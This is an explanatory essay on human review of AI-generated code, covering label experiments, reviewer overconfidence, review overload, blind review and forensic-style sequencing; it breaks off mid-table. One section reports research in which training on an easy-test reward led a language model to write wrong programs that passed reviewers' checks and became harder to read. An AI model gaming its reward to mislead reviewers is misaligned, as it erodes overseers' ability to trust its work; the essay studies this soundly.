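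A second possible explanation is how much of the work the machine supposedly did, but this doesn't fit all the results. Huang's students believed they were judging a machine working alone. Microsoft's engineers were judging a colleague who had used a tool and was still responsible for the result, which could make AI use seem less worrying. However, Acar and colleagues found a penalty even when they described an engineer using a tool. Bertram and colleagues described a machine working alone and found no detectable drop in acceptance.

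Research outside programming points the other way. In thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which Butler and colleagues summarise, people trusted someone less after they disclosed using AI, and trusted them less than an AI system doing the same job alone. Schilke and Reimann argue that shared work makes it unclear who is responsible. They found that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology but did not disappear, and they expect it to last as AI spreads. The Microsoft result is evidence against that forecast at one company, where nearly everyone uses AI and is comfortable saying so.

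The wording and placement of the label may matter too. Microsoft's engineers saw the label as a plain sentence, while Khojah's participants saw a highlighted block with a date and a prompt. Some AI coding tools now add a standard line naming the AI as a co-author of the change. Butler and colleagues note that reviewers may respond differently to this line than to the sentence in their experiment.

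### Did anyone check whether the verdicts were right?

Rejecting code is an error only if the code was correct, and Huang and colleagues did not score their students' verdicts against an answer key. The small gap in acceptance rates between code labeled as a computer's and code labeled as a man's could therefore mean that students rejected more correct code when it carried the computer label, caught more faults in it, or did neither.

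Students in the study by Bertram and colleagues gave the right verdict on 65% of the patches with a machine label and 60% of those with a human label. With so few verdicts, true accuracy with the machine label could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points lower to 30 points higher than with the human label. The study reports a single accuracy figure for each label, which doesn't separate bad patches accepted from good patches rejected.

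Two other studies used code with planted faults but did not measure whether reviewers found them. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the reviews realistic, and told participants that nobody would assess their performance. Butler and colleagues used eight planted faults across three pieces of code, but they analysed ratings and the number of comments, and did not ask participants whether the code was correct.

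The Microsoft data could still answer part of the question. Participants attached their comments to particular lines, so researchers could use them to count how often reviewers found each planted fault under each label. All 447 engineers reviewed every piece of code, about half of them with the AI label. For a fault that half of the reviewers find, this would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points between the labels. Combining the eight faults would make smaller differences detectable. Comments were optional for the first participants, so the count would miss some faults that people saw but didn't report.

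Such a count would show whether the label helps or hinders reviewers in finding real faults, but it would show little about false rejects. Only the fourth piece of code, a tic-tac-toe game, had no planted faults, and one piece is too few to show how reviewers treat correct code in general. Measuring both kinds of error would take an experiment that varies the label and the correctness of the code independently, with a clear verdict on every piece.

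## Why do reviewers accept AI-generated code that is wrong?

An AI label makes some reviewers distrust code, but reviewers also approve AI-generated code that doesn't work. They may do so because they expect the AI system to be right, but a persuasive explanation, too little time, too much code to read or a well-hidden fault can also lead them to approve faulty code. Counting wrong approvals therefore cannot show that they happened because reviewers expected the AI to be right.

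### Judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true at that point in a program. If it is false, the program stops with an error. Here are two assertions that an AI system might write for the median function, where `xs` is the list and `result` is the value the function returned:

```python
assert min(xs) <= result <= max(xs)
assert result in xs
```

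The first assertion is correct, because a median always lies between the smallest and largest values. But it is incomplete, because the faulty function passes it. The second is incorrect, though it looks just as sensible. The usual median of [1, 2, 3, 4] is 2.5, which isn't in the list, so this assertion would reject a working function and accept the faulty one.

Some researchers want people to review short assertions like these instead of the longer programs that the assertions check. This would help only if reviewers can tell good assertions from bad ones. Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* with 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. For each of 26 short functions, they chose one correct and one incorrect assertion, all from older OpenAI models. Each participant saw ten functions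 with one assertion apiece and judged whether the assertion described the function accurately, assuming that the function was right.

| Assertion | Judged correct | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 51.0% | 49.0% |

Participants accepted about half of the incorrect assertions and about three quarters of the correct ones, so their approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct. If half of the assertions are correct to begin with, one that a participant approves has a 59% chance of being correct. If 90% are correct to begin with, review reduces the share of incorrect assertions from 10% to about 7%, but also rejects about a quarter of the correct ones.

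Participants' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore not have revealed which judgments were wrong.

Kaufman and Murali suggest that developers may be biased towards accepting AI-written assertions. The sensitivity and threshold measures described earlier give a rough idea of how large this bias would have to be. Pooling all the answers gives a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −0.33, which is a lenient threshold. A reviewer with this sensitivity who considered wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an assertion equally bad would choose that threshold if they expected 55% of the assertions to be correct. Half were actually correct, so a very slight bias in the reviewer's expectations would be enough to explain the leniency. If the same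 reviewer had expected 80% to be correct, they should have accepted about 97% of the incorrect assertions.

Leniency was also the smaller problem. With a neutral threshold and the same sensitivity, participants would have accepted 38% of the incorrect assertions instead of 51%, but they would also have rejected 38% of the correct ones instead of 26%. Their overall accuracy would have stayed at about 62%. To do much better, they needed to distinguish correct from incorrect assertions more reliably.

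Results for individual functions also count against general trust in AI as the main cause. One function lists the values that two lists share, giving each value once. Its incorrect assertion did not remove repeated values, and only 10% of participants noticed, while 92% accepted the correct assertion. For a function about matching brackets, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Each of these figures comes from perhaps a dozen answers. Still, people who trusted whatever an AI system wrote would not have rejected a correct assertion so often.

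The programmers' experience and their use of AI tools did not predict their accuracy. This doesn't rule out an effect of trust, because a more trusting person would do better on correct assertions and worse on incorrect ones, so their overall accuracy might not change.

### Explanations that raise confidence

AI systems often explain the code they write, and a reviewer might expect the explanation to help. Kaufman and Murali therefore showed some assertions with a plain-English comment and others without one. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others left out one of its conditions, added an extra one, or did both.

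Even exact comments did not make participants detectably more accurate than no comment. Participants were least accurate with incomplete comments, judging 54.3% of assertions correctly compared with 62.7% with no comment, although that gap could be chance. Their odds of a right answer were about 40% lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). This is moderate evidence, because the researchers made several comparisons without adjusting for their number. Participants were also more confident on average with incomplete comments than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99).

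Suppose an AI system combined the two median assertions above into one and added the comment "checks that the result lies between the smallest and largest values". The comment is true but incomplete, because the code also requires the result to be in the list. A reviewer who compares the comment with the specification will find that they agree, and may not notice the extra requirement. Participants who saw incomplete comments spent about 112 seconds on each assertion, compared with 94 seconds for those who saw none, so hurrying does not explain their greater confidence. They may have spent the extra time on the comment and counted that as checking the code.

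Reviewers can also accept wrong code without having a favourable expectation of the AI system. They can start with no opinion of it, or a poor one, and become confident while reading its explanation.

### Haste in everyday programming

Kaufman and Murali's participants judged prepared examples, whereas the 14 developers in the study by Zhou and colleagues worked on their own projects. Each developer worked for an hour over a video call, using AI tools of their choice and thinking aloud. The researchers interviewed them afterwards, then divided the recordings into actions, such as editing a line, running the program or copying a suggestion. They labelled each action with any of 15 categories of bias that seemed to apply, and discussed the labels until they agreed.

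Bias appeared in 56.4% of the 808 actions that involved an AI tool. The most common category in these actions was instant gratification, or preferring a quick result even if it causes problems later, with 156 cases. Preferring a suggestion because it came from an automated source, which includes automation bias, had 102 cases, and favouring what one already believed had 77.

One student doubted that styling code from ChatGPT would work but pasted it in anyway because trying it was quick, and it broke the page. This was a false accept without a favourable expectation. A professional who didn't want to deal with HTML copied a complete program from ChatGPT without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until something ran without an error, seven minutes later. A third developer's low expectation led to a false reject. He had received a bad debugging suggestion from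 ChatGPT and dismissed a later, correct one because it seemed to be the same thing again.

These cases are more informative than the percentages, which depend on researchers deciding why somebody acted as they did. The researchers discussed their labels until they agreed, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently. The statistical tests also treat the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people, which makes the difference between AI-related and other actions look more certain than it is.

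Zhou and colleagues also labelled the same recordings with categories from a study of programmers who worked without language models. They found bias in 47% of actions, compared with 46% in the older study. This comparison does not suggest that AI tools made biased actions more common overall, although the two studies involved different people and tasks.

The study offers little independent evidence that the actions researchers labelled as biased had worse results. Developers later undid 29.8% of the AI-related actions labelled as biased and 29.0% of the other AI-related actions, the second figure being calculated from the published totals. If the labels identified poor decisions, the gap should have been larger. However, undoing an action is an imperfect sign of a mistake, because wrongly accepted code stays in place if nobody notices the error.

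### Code that passes the reviewer's usual checks

Reviewers may also accept wrong code because its faults lie where they seldom look. Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If people approve wrong answers that look right, this training may lead the model to produce more of them.

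Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in programming. They had too few human ratings of code to train on, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Ten students then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run it on their own inputs.

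After the model was trained, students approved 14 percentage points more of its programs, but the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs that students wrongly accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student tried, but afterwards some passed all three to five of a student's tests. The code also became harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer small functions.

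The students did not know which version of the model had written a program, so they had no reason to expect more of the later version. They also spent slightly longer on the later version's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Neither higher expectations nor less effort can easily explain the rise in false accepts, so it must have come mainly from the programs themselves.

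*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes whether ordinary training would have this effect. They found that Wen and colleagues' software cut short about 35% of the programming problems shown to the model and limited the length of its answers. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check. When Chandna and colleagues corrected similar flaws in a separate experiment on reading comprehension, training made the model's answers more accurate instead of merely more persuasive.

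The critics did not repeat the programming experiment or ask people to judge any answers. In a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of the effect on programming. Wen and colleagues reply there that many companies also cut off long inputs during training. The students still accepted wrong code, but the dispute makes the experiment weaker evidence about how commercial models behave.

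### Trust and insecure code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early experiment on misplaced confidence in AI-generated code, though its participants were writing programs, not reviewing finished ones. The researchers gave 47 people, most of them students, five security-related tasks. Thirty-three participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not.

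People with the AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. When asked to add a record to a database, 36% of them left the program open to SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types text that the database runs as a command. Only 7% of those without it (one person out of 14) did the same. Across all the tasks, after adjusting for experience, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Even so, on every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs.

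Within the assistant group, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more. In a task about restricting file access, those with insecure answers rated their trust in it at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, but only four people gave secure answers. One participant said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

Perry and colleagues waited until after the tasks to ask participants how much they trusted the assistant. High trust may have led people to accept bad suggestions, but people who believed they had written secure code would also have rated the assistant highly. A lack of security knowledge could explain both the trust and the mistakes, since people who know about a security problem are more likely to notice it in the assistant's code and then trust the assistant less. In the encryption task, participants with no security experience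 copied 22% of the assistant's outputs directly, compared with 9% for those who had some.

Other research suggests that the security risk is smaller. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people who wrote C code with an assistant produced about 10% more security bugs. Perry and colleagues' C task showed no large difference either. The 2024 article also cites a replication in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%. Codex is now several generations old, so the security results are a poor guide to current tools. Kaufman and Murali found similar overconfidence, so the finding about confidence has held up better.

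### More code than reviewers can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

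People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. Automated review grew from 19% of pull requests to 84%, so some code that no person reviewed was still checked automatically.

Overloaded reviewers may approve code they have barely read, whatever they think of AI. If trust in AI had made the reviewers careless, they should have been more lenient with AI-generated changes than with others. He et al. compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes that the company had labelled as AI-authored were about as likely as the rest to receive a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. This comparison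 gives no sign that reviewers were more lenient with AI-generated changes, although the company did not choose at random which changes to label, so other differences could have affected the results.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code, but He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. Reviewers may therefore examine some AI-generated changes more closely than human ones and leave others unreviewed.

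Nobody checked whether the company's approvals were correct. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both results are evidence against a sudden, large increase in bad code. But subtle faults can go unnoticed for longer than the week or two in which the researchers looked for fixes, so reviewers may still have approved more faulty code than before.

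### What is left for expectation to explain?

Reviewers can wrongly accept code more often than they wrongly reject it, even if they have no prior expectation about whether it is correct. Suppose a reviewer approves any code in which she finds no fault. If she finds a fault in half of the wrong code and never imagines one in correct code, she will accept 50% of the wrong code and reject none of the correct code.

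Kaufman and Murali's other possible explanation for their result is that the errors were hard to spot. Participants took 123 seconds on average when they spotted an incorrect assertion, compared with 97 seconds when they accepted one. The incorrect assertions had slightly more complicated logic than the correct ones, but this did not explain the difference in accuracy. However, measures of complexity may miss what makes an error hard to see. For example, the incorrect assertion about the median, `result in xs`, is shorter and simpler than the correct one.

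A follow-up study suggests that people can overcome some of the difficulty. Ten other programmers thought aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions, and got 39 of 50 right, or 78%. Participants in the main experiment would have scored about 56% on the same mix of assertions. Explaining their reasoning may have helped the ten programmers, but they may also have been more skilled. They relied on intuition in 12 of their judgements and got seven of those wrong, compared with four of the other 38. They may have used intuition when an assertion was hard, so intuition may not have caused the errors.

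The studies differ in what they recorded about expectations:

| Study | Evidence about what people expected |
|---|---|
| Kaufman and Murali | None; a bias towards acceptance is one of their two suggested explanations |
| Zhou and colleagues | Inferred from what developers did and said |
| Wen and colleagues | None, but the students did not know which version wrote each program |
| Perry and colleagues | Ratings of trust, collected after the tasks |
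| He and colleagues | None; they analysed records of reviews |

None of the five studies measured people's expectations before they judged the code. Kaufman and Murali's experiment could easily be adapted to do this by asking participants, before they see any assertions, what share they expect to be correct. If those with higher expectations then accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect assertions, expectation would be a plausible cause. To test this directly, the researchers could truthfully tell one random group that half of its assertions were correct and another that 80% of its assertions were, then compare how the groups judged the assertions they had in common. A lower threshold for accepting assertions in the second group could still be sound reasoning, but lower sensitivity to whether they were correct would be a sign of bias.

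## How much does blind review help?

In a blind review, nobody tells the reviewer who or what wrote the code. An AI label therefore can't lower the reviewer's opinion of a colleague or lead them to look for one kind of fault, as it did for some participants in the label experiments. But a reviewer who believes that most new code comes from AI systems, and that most of it is bad, can still distrust the code without a label. Blinding also doesn't remove the effects of personal taste or the inconsistency that makes the same person decide differently on another day.

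Blinding also doesn't help reviewers find faults. Hiding the source can improve a verdict only if knowing the source would have distorted it. The reviewer who tested the median function only on lists of odd length would have approved it no matter who wrote it.

### METR's maintainers and the golden baseline

METR's study shows how much disagreement remains when reviewers aren't told the source of the code. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated changes and 47 golden patches. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Five AI models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the AI-generated changes for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults and requests in open-source projects. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR paid them by the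 hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches, and METR divides by that figure to allow for how strict and how variable they were:

adjusted score = share of AI changes accepted ÷ share of golden patches accepted

In METR's worked example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes and 68% of human changes that had already been merged, so the model scores 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

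After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate of the benchmark's automated grader. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the grader and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every change that failed the grader. This assumption has some support, because maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes for 27 problems and found only one problem on which the grader had rejected a valid fix.

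The baseline comes from 47 patches, and METR's published ranges don't include the uncertainty from that small sample. By a rough calculation, the true acceptance rate for golden patches could be from 54% to 80%. The 34% in the example would then become 43% to 63%. The average gap to the grader would be between 15 and 29 points, so the gap is real but its size is not well established.

The adjustment also assumes that taste and inconsistency make maintainers reject sound AI code as often as sound human code. It can't correct for prejudice among maintainers who recognise AI code, because that prejudice would lower the acceptance rate for AI changes without changing the baseline. Human authors could also revise their patches after feedback, while each model had a single attempt, so METR does not present the result as a fair comparison between people and AI systems.

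The reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that failed at their core function. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. Complaints about code quality leave more room for bias than complaints about function. Other people can check whether a change fixes the reported fault, but nobody can prove a maintainer wrong for calling it verbose, and a suspicion about who wrote the code could easily have contributed to that judgment.

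METR also checked whether the order of the reviews mattered. The maintainers saw several solutions to the same problem, so a bad early one might have made them harsher towards the rest. METR had therefore sent out the changes in waves, with at most one solution to each problem per wave. Among changes for the same problem, and controlling for the model, acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.67). The plausible range runs from a fall of about 6 points per wave to a rise of about 9. This rules out a drastic fall in acceptance, but not a fall of a few points per wave, which would add up over several waves.

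### Could the maintainers tell who wrote what?

Blinded reviewers in METR's study may still have been able to tell which patches were AI-written, and METR doesn't claim otherwise. The human-written golden patches were already part of projects the reviewers maintain, so a reviewer might have remembered one. AI-written code also has stylistic patterns and typical mistakes that can reveal its origin.

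The mix of changes was also a clue to authorship. METR had told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which or how many. AI models had written 86% of the total, so a maintainer who assumed an AI author every time would usually have been right. That assumption would have done little harm to the comparison, because any prejudice would also have lowered the acceptance rate of golden patches, and dividing by that rate would have removed much of the effect. Recognising the golden patches would have done more harm, because maintainers might then have accepted more of them, making the baseline too high and the adjusted AI scores too low.

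METR reports no guesses from the maintainers about which changes were AI-generated, so we can't tell how well the blinding worked. The maintainers also knew that the changes had passed an automated grader, which gave them an expectation that blinding didn't remove.

The most important limitation is that every maintainer in the study was blinded, so the study can't show what blinding changed. METR would have had to reveal the source of a random half of the changes and compare the two halves. Even that comparison would have reliably detected only a large effect. With 296 AI changes split evenly, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in acceptance. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400 reviews in each half, and more if one maintainer's verdicts tend to be similar.

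Blind review might help more if the comments' writing style were disguised too. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models*, Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025) asked four judges to rank four anonymous review comments, one from ChatGPT and three from people, on each of 280 pieces of code. The judges preferred ChatGPT's comments, even to the answers that the original askers had accepted. But ChatGPT's grammar was noticeably more polished, so the judges could sometimes have guessed the source, or just liked the prose. Heumüller and Ortmeier propose having an AI system polish the human comments too, then checking that judges can no longer tell which are which.

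A team could blind its code reviews by running every change through the same formatter and hiding the comments. This would remove clues about whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but reviewers couldn't catch mistakes in the hidden comments.

### Anonymous authors at Google

Companies have more experience with hiding the names of human authors, and they have a reason to try it. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) report that the pushback authors get from reviewers at Google varies with all four characteristics. They estimate that this pushback takes up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at the company.

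*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, reports the main field experiment, which also comes from Google. In early 2019, the researchers gave volunteers a browser extension that hid the code author's name in the review tool and in email. Three hundred engineers reported on 5,217 anonymous reviews, and a randomly chosen control group of 95 reported on 1,935 reviews with the names showing. After approving each anonymous change, the reviewer tried to name its author.

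| Guess | Normal reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77% | 5% |
| Too uncertain to guess | 21% | 95% |
| Wrong | 2% | Under 1% |

Reviewers usually recognised the author from the part of the code base being changed or the kind of change, and often the author had contacted them about it. Readability reviews, in which a certified engineer checks the style, go to somebody picked at random from a long queue, so the author and reviewer rarely know each other. If reviewers who guess correctly are as biased as they would be with the name shown, anonymity could have removed at most about a quarter of the bias in normal reviews, but nearly all of it in readability reviews. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suspect that it removes somewhat more, because reviewers who see no name are reminded to judge the code and remain slightly unsure who wrote it, but they did not test either idea.

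Anonymity added little time to reviews. They took slightly longer during the experiment in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. Anonymously reviewed changes were not detectably more likely to be undone later than changes the same people had reviewed before or after the experiment. When asked about the main benefit, a third of respondents said they had reviewed more thoroughly. One engineer who couldn't be sure that the author was an expert said "it made me pay more attention to the content than I would have otherwise". About another third saw no benefit, often because they knew who the author was anyway.

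None of this shows that the verdicts became fairer or more accurate. The experiment was too small to measure bias, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues say, so they asked about fairness instead. Afterwards, 31% of the reviewers thought anonymity had made their reviews fairer, and 66% thought it had made no difference. Authors who had unknowingly received an anonymous review felt no more fairly treated than other authors.

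The high guess rate may not carry over to AI-generated code. A reviewer who recognises a colleague from the files changed still doesn't know if that colleague used an AI system. But a reviewer who knows that the colleague uses one for everything already has most of the information an AI label would provide.

### When the name was not the problem

In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) compared blind and open reviews of the same code and found no gender bias that blinding could remove. They first examined about 60,000 practice interviews from a website where programmers solve problems in front of each other over video. Women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were about 0.12 standard deviations lower than men's, and automated measures of code performance explained only half of the difference.

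The researchers then had computer science students rate a sample of the same code without any video. The students saw the programmer's first name for a random half of the ratings and only initials for the rest. They rated men's and women's code alike even when they saw first names, so hiding the names made no difference. In the interviews, the gender gap was wider when the conversation lasted longer, so Amer and colleagues conclude that the bias arises from talking face to face.

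The students were a different group from the interviewers, though the researchers chose them to be similar. Prejudice about gender may also work differently from prejudice about AI. But the lesson about method still applies. If reviewers become lenient because an AI system's explanation is fluent, or because a change is too long to read, removing the system's name won't help. Hiding the AI label would also have done little for the Microsoft engineers who rated code the same with and without it.

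An earlier experiment on the same website is relevant to what METR told its maintainers. The site offered automated tests to randomly chosen pairs before they rated each other. Ratings rose for everyone, but the gender gap did not change. The tests may have made evaluators more generous, or they may have helped programmers correct their code during the interview. If generosity was the cause, telling reviewers that code has passed a grader may also make them more likely to accept it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

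### What blinding does in medicine

Researchers have measured the effect of blinding much better in clinical trials, where somebody has to decide if a wound has healed or a patient has improved. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), collected 21 trials with 4,391 patients in which two kinds of assessor had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. One kind knew which treatment each patient had received and the other did not. For each trial, they compared the two results:

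ratio = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

An odds ratio here is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the comparison group, so a ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better. The average was 0.64, with a plausible range from 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and half the patients in each group fail to recover. With a ratio of 0.64 and no error in the comparison group, unblinded assessors would report that only 39% of treated patients had failed to recover.

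Yet blinded and unblinded assessors typically agreed on 78% of the patients, and changing the verdict on a median of just 3% would have removed the bias from a trial. Most disagreements must have cancelled out, while a few consistently favoured the treatment. A software team that compares blind and open reviews might likewise find that they mostly agree, decide that blinding is pointless, and overlook a small, consistent bias against one source.

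Later evidence is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect of blinding across all outcomes combined (a ratio of 1.01), but a clear effect for outcomes that depend on judgement. One of its figures for the latter is the 0.64 from Hróbjartsson and colleagues, so the two sources are not independent. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no effect on reports of harm in 858 trials, even for harms that were a matter of judgement.

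The negligible pooled effect and the finding on harms both come from comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may differ in many other ways. Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patients avoids that problem. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore rates the evidence for bias as moderately certain when it comes from comparisons within trials and weak when it comes from comparisons between trials.

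Code review involves both objective and subjective judgements. What the median function returns for [1, 2, 3, 4] is as objective as a laboratory value, and a reviewer's hopes can't change it. Deciding from reading the code whether a large change will break something elsewhere is more subjective, like judging a wound. Blinding should therefore matter most when reviewers read code without running it. We can't use the size of the effect in medical trials to estimate the effect in code review, because trial assessors often hope that the treatment works, while code reviewers may be biased for or against AI.

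### What the reviewer gives up

Facebook's head of engineering reportedly rejected the idea of anonymous code review as counterproductive. Of the Google reviewers who described a drawback of anonymous review, 48% missed context that the author's name would have given them, such as why the change was needed, how urgent it was, or how well the author knew that part of the code.

The source of code can also be evidence of whether it is correct, as we saw with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 functions from a model that gets 40% right and 1,000 from a model that gets 90% right. As in the earlier example, correct code looks right to him 90% of the time and wrong code looks right 40% of the time. Assume that accepting wrong code is as bad as rejecting correct code. The table shows how many functions he would misjudge.

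| Reviewer | Weaker model | Stronger model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the source and reads accurately | 280 | 100 | 380 |
| Knows the source and misreads 30% of the weaker model's good-looking code | 316 | 100 | 416 |
| Doesn't know the source | 280 | 130 | 410 |

A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote each function has to give every function the same 65% chance of being correct, so he accepts what looks right and rejects what looks wrong. This makes him too strict with the stronger model. He rejects 90 of its correct functions because they look wrong, and catches only 60 of its incorrect ones.

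Blinding helps only slightly in this example. It would do harm if the reviewer misread less than a quarter of the weaker model's good-looking code, and it would help more if he misread more. The figures are invented and would differ for other models. If the two sources had equally good records, the reviewer would have no legitimate use for knowing which one wrote the code, and hiding the source would not reduce accuracy.

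Blind review can also conflict with a project's rules. A project may require authors to disclose that they used AI, and a disclosure in the pull request's description is usually one of the first things a reviewer reads. The project may want this information for reasons largely unrelated to correctness, such as copyright or knowing whether anyone can answer questions about the code. Hiding the disclosure permanently would defeat the rule, but a project could hide it until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict if the rule only covers what authors must disclose, not when each reviewer sees it.

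### Judge first, then reveal the source

Forensic scientists have worked out how to do this because they face the same difficulty. A fingerprint examiner may hear that the suspect has confessed, which is evidence of guilt but has no bearing on the pattern of ridges. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, examiners in an early experiment changed 17% of their own judgements when they saw the same prints again, this time believing that the suspect had either confessed or had a verified alibi.

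In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) start from the finding that people can reach different decisions when they receive the same information in a different order, and they propose controlling that order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that an expert using this method examines the evidence itself and forms an opinion before learning anything else. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing. The expert then receives further information in an order based on how likely it is to bias them, how objective it is and how relevant it is.

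The method also applies to information that examiners need. A fingerprint examiner can't make a match without the suspect's print, but seeing it too early can mislead them. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a workflow in which examiners see the reference print only after they have analysed the mark from the crime scene. Otherwise they tend to work backwards from the clear print and find features in the blurred mark that aren't there. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI's move towards such a sequence to its mistaken fingerprint identification of a man named Mayfield, in which this kind of circular reasoning played a part.

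A reviewer who reads an AI system's explanation before its code runs a similar risk, since he may see in the code what the explanation has just described. For a pull request, the sequence might be:

1. Read the specification and write down a few inputs with the results it requires.
2. Read the code without the author's name, the AI label or the explanation, and record any faults, a first verdict and how sure you are.
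3. Read the explanation and the test results, and note anything that changes your mind.
4. Learn the source and give the final verdict, with a reason if it differs from the first.

The first step fixes the required results in advance, as the precise prediction about the median function did. It is harder to decide when the reviewer should see test results. They are objective and relevant, but a reviewer who sees them may conclude that there is nothing left to find. Showing them third lets the reviewer look for faults before learning that the code has passed.

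In the example with two models, this sequence would bring the errors back down to 380, the number for a reviewer who knows the source and reads accurately. The reviewer records how the code looks before he learns its source, so he can't misread it to fit the source. Then he uses the model's record as evidence, once. He will sometimes accept a function that looked wrong if it came from the stronger model, though running it would be better. He may then revise his verdict, but he can't change his note about how the code looked, or the source will influence his reading after all.

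Reviewers might not behave so sensibly. The experiments on commitment suggest that recording a verdict helps people resist outside opinion, but also that people give less weight to evidence that contradicts their own choices. A reviewer could therefore stick to the first verdict and ignore a relevant fact about the source. Asking for a probability at the second step, and expecting it to change, might make this less likely.

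*Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is still unclear how investigators could apply the method at a real crime scene, where they can't control the order in which information arrives. Laboratories have more control, and CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers them a worksheet for using the method in casework. Code review is similar to laboratory work in this respect, since a review tool could hide the name and description until the reviewer has entered a verdict, although it couldn't hide what the reviewer hears from colleagues.

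For anonymous code review, Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the author's time zone from the start and the name after they approve the change, while letting them uncover the name earlier if necessary. During the experiment, reviewers did so in fewer than 1% of reviews, sometimes for legitimate reasons. For example, one reviewer needed to know who was adding themselves to the list of people in charge of the code.

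### AI judges notice the wrapping too

An AI reviewer sees only what it is given and has no colleagues to recognise, but even in a blind review it reads the comments and names in the code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six language models as judges of solutions to programming problems. They took 200 problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each, and removed all comments. Then they changed the code without affecting what it did, by adding a comment, replacing variable names with random letters, or inserting a function that the program never used.

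These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the Python solutions, with sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) calculated from the published accuracy.

| Comment added to the code | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | d′ | c |
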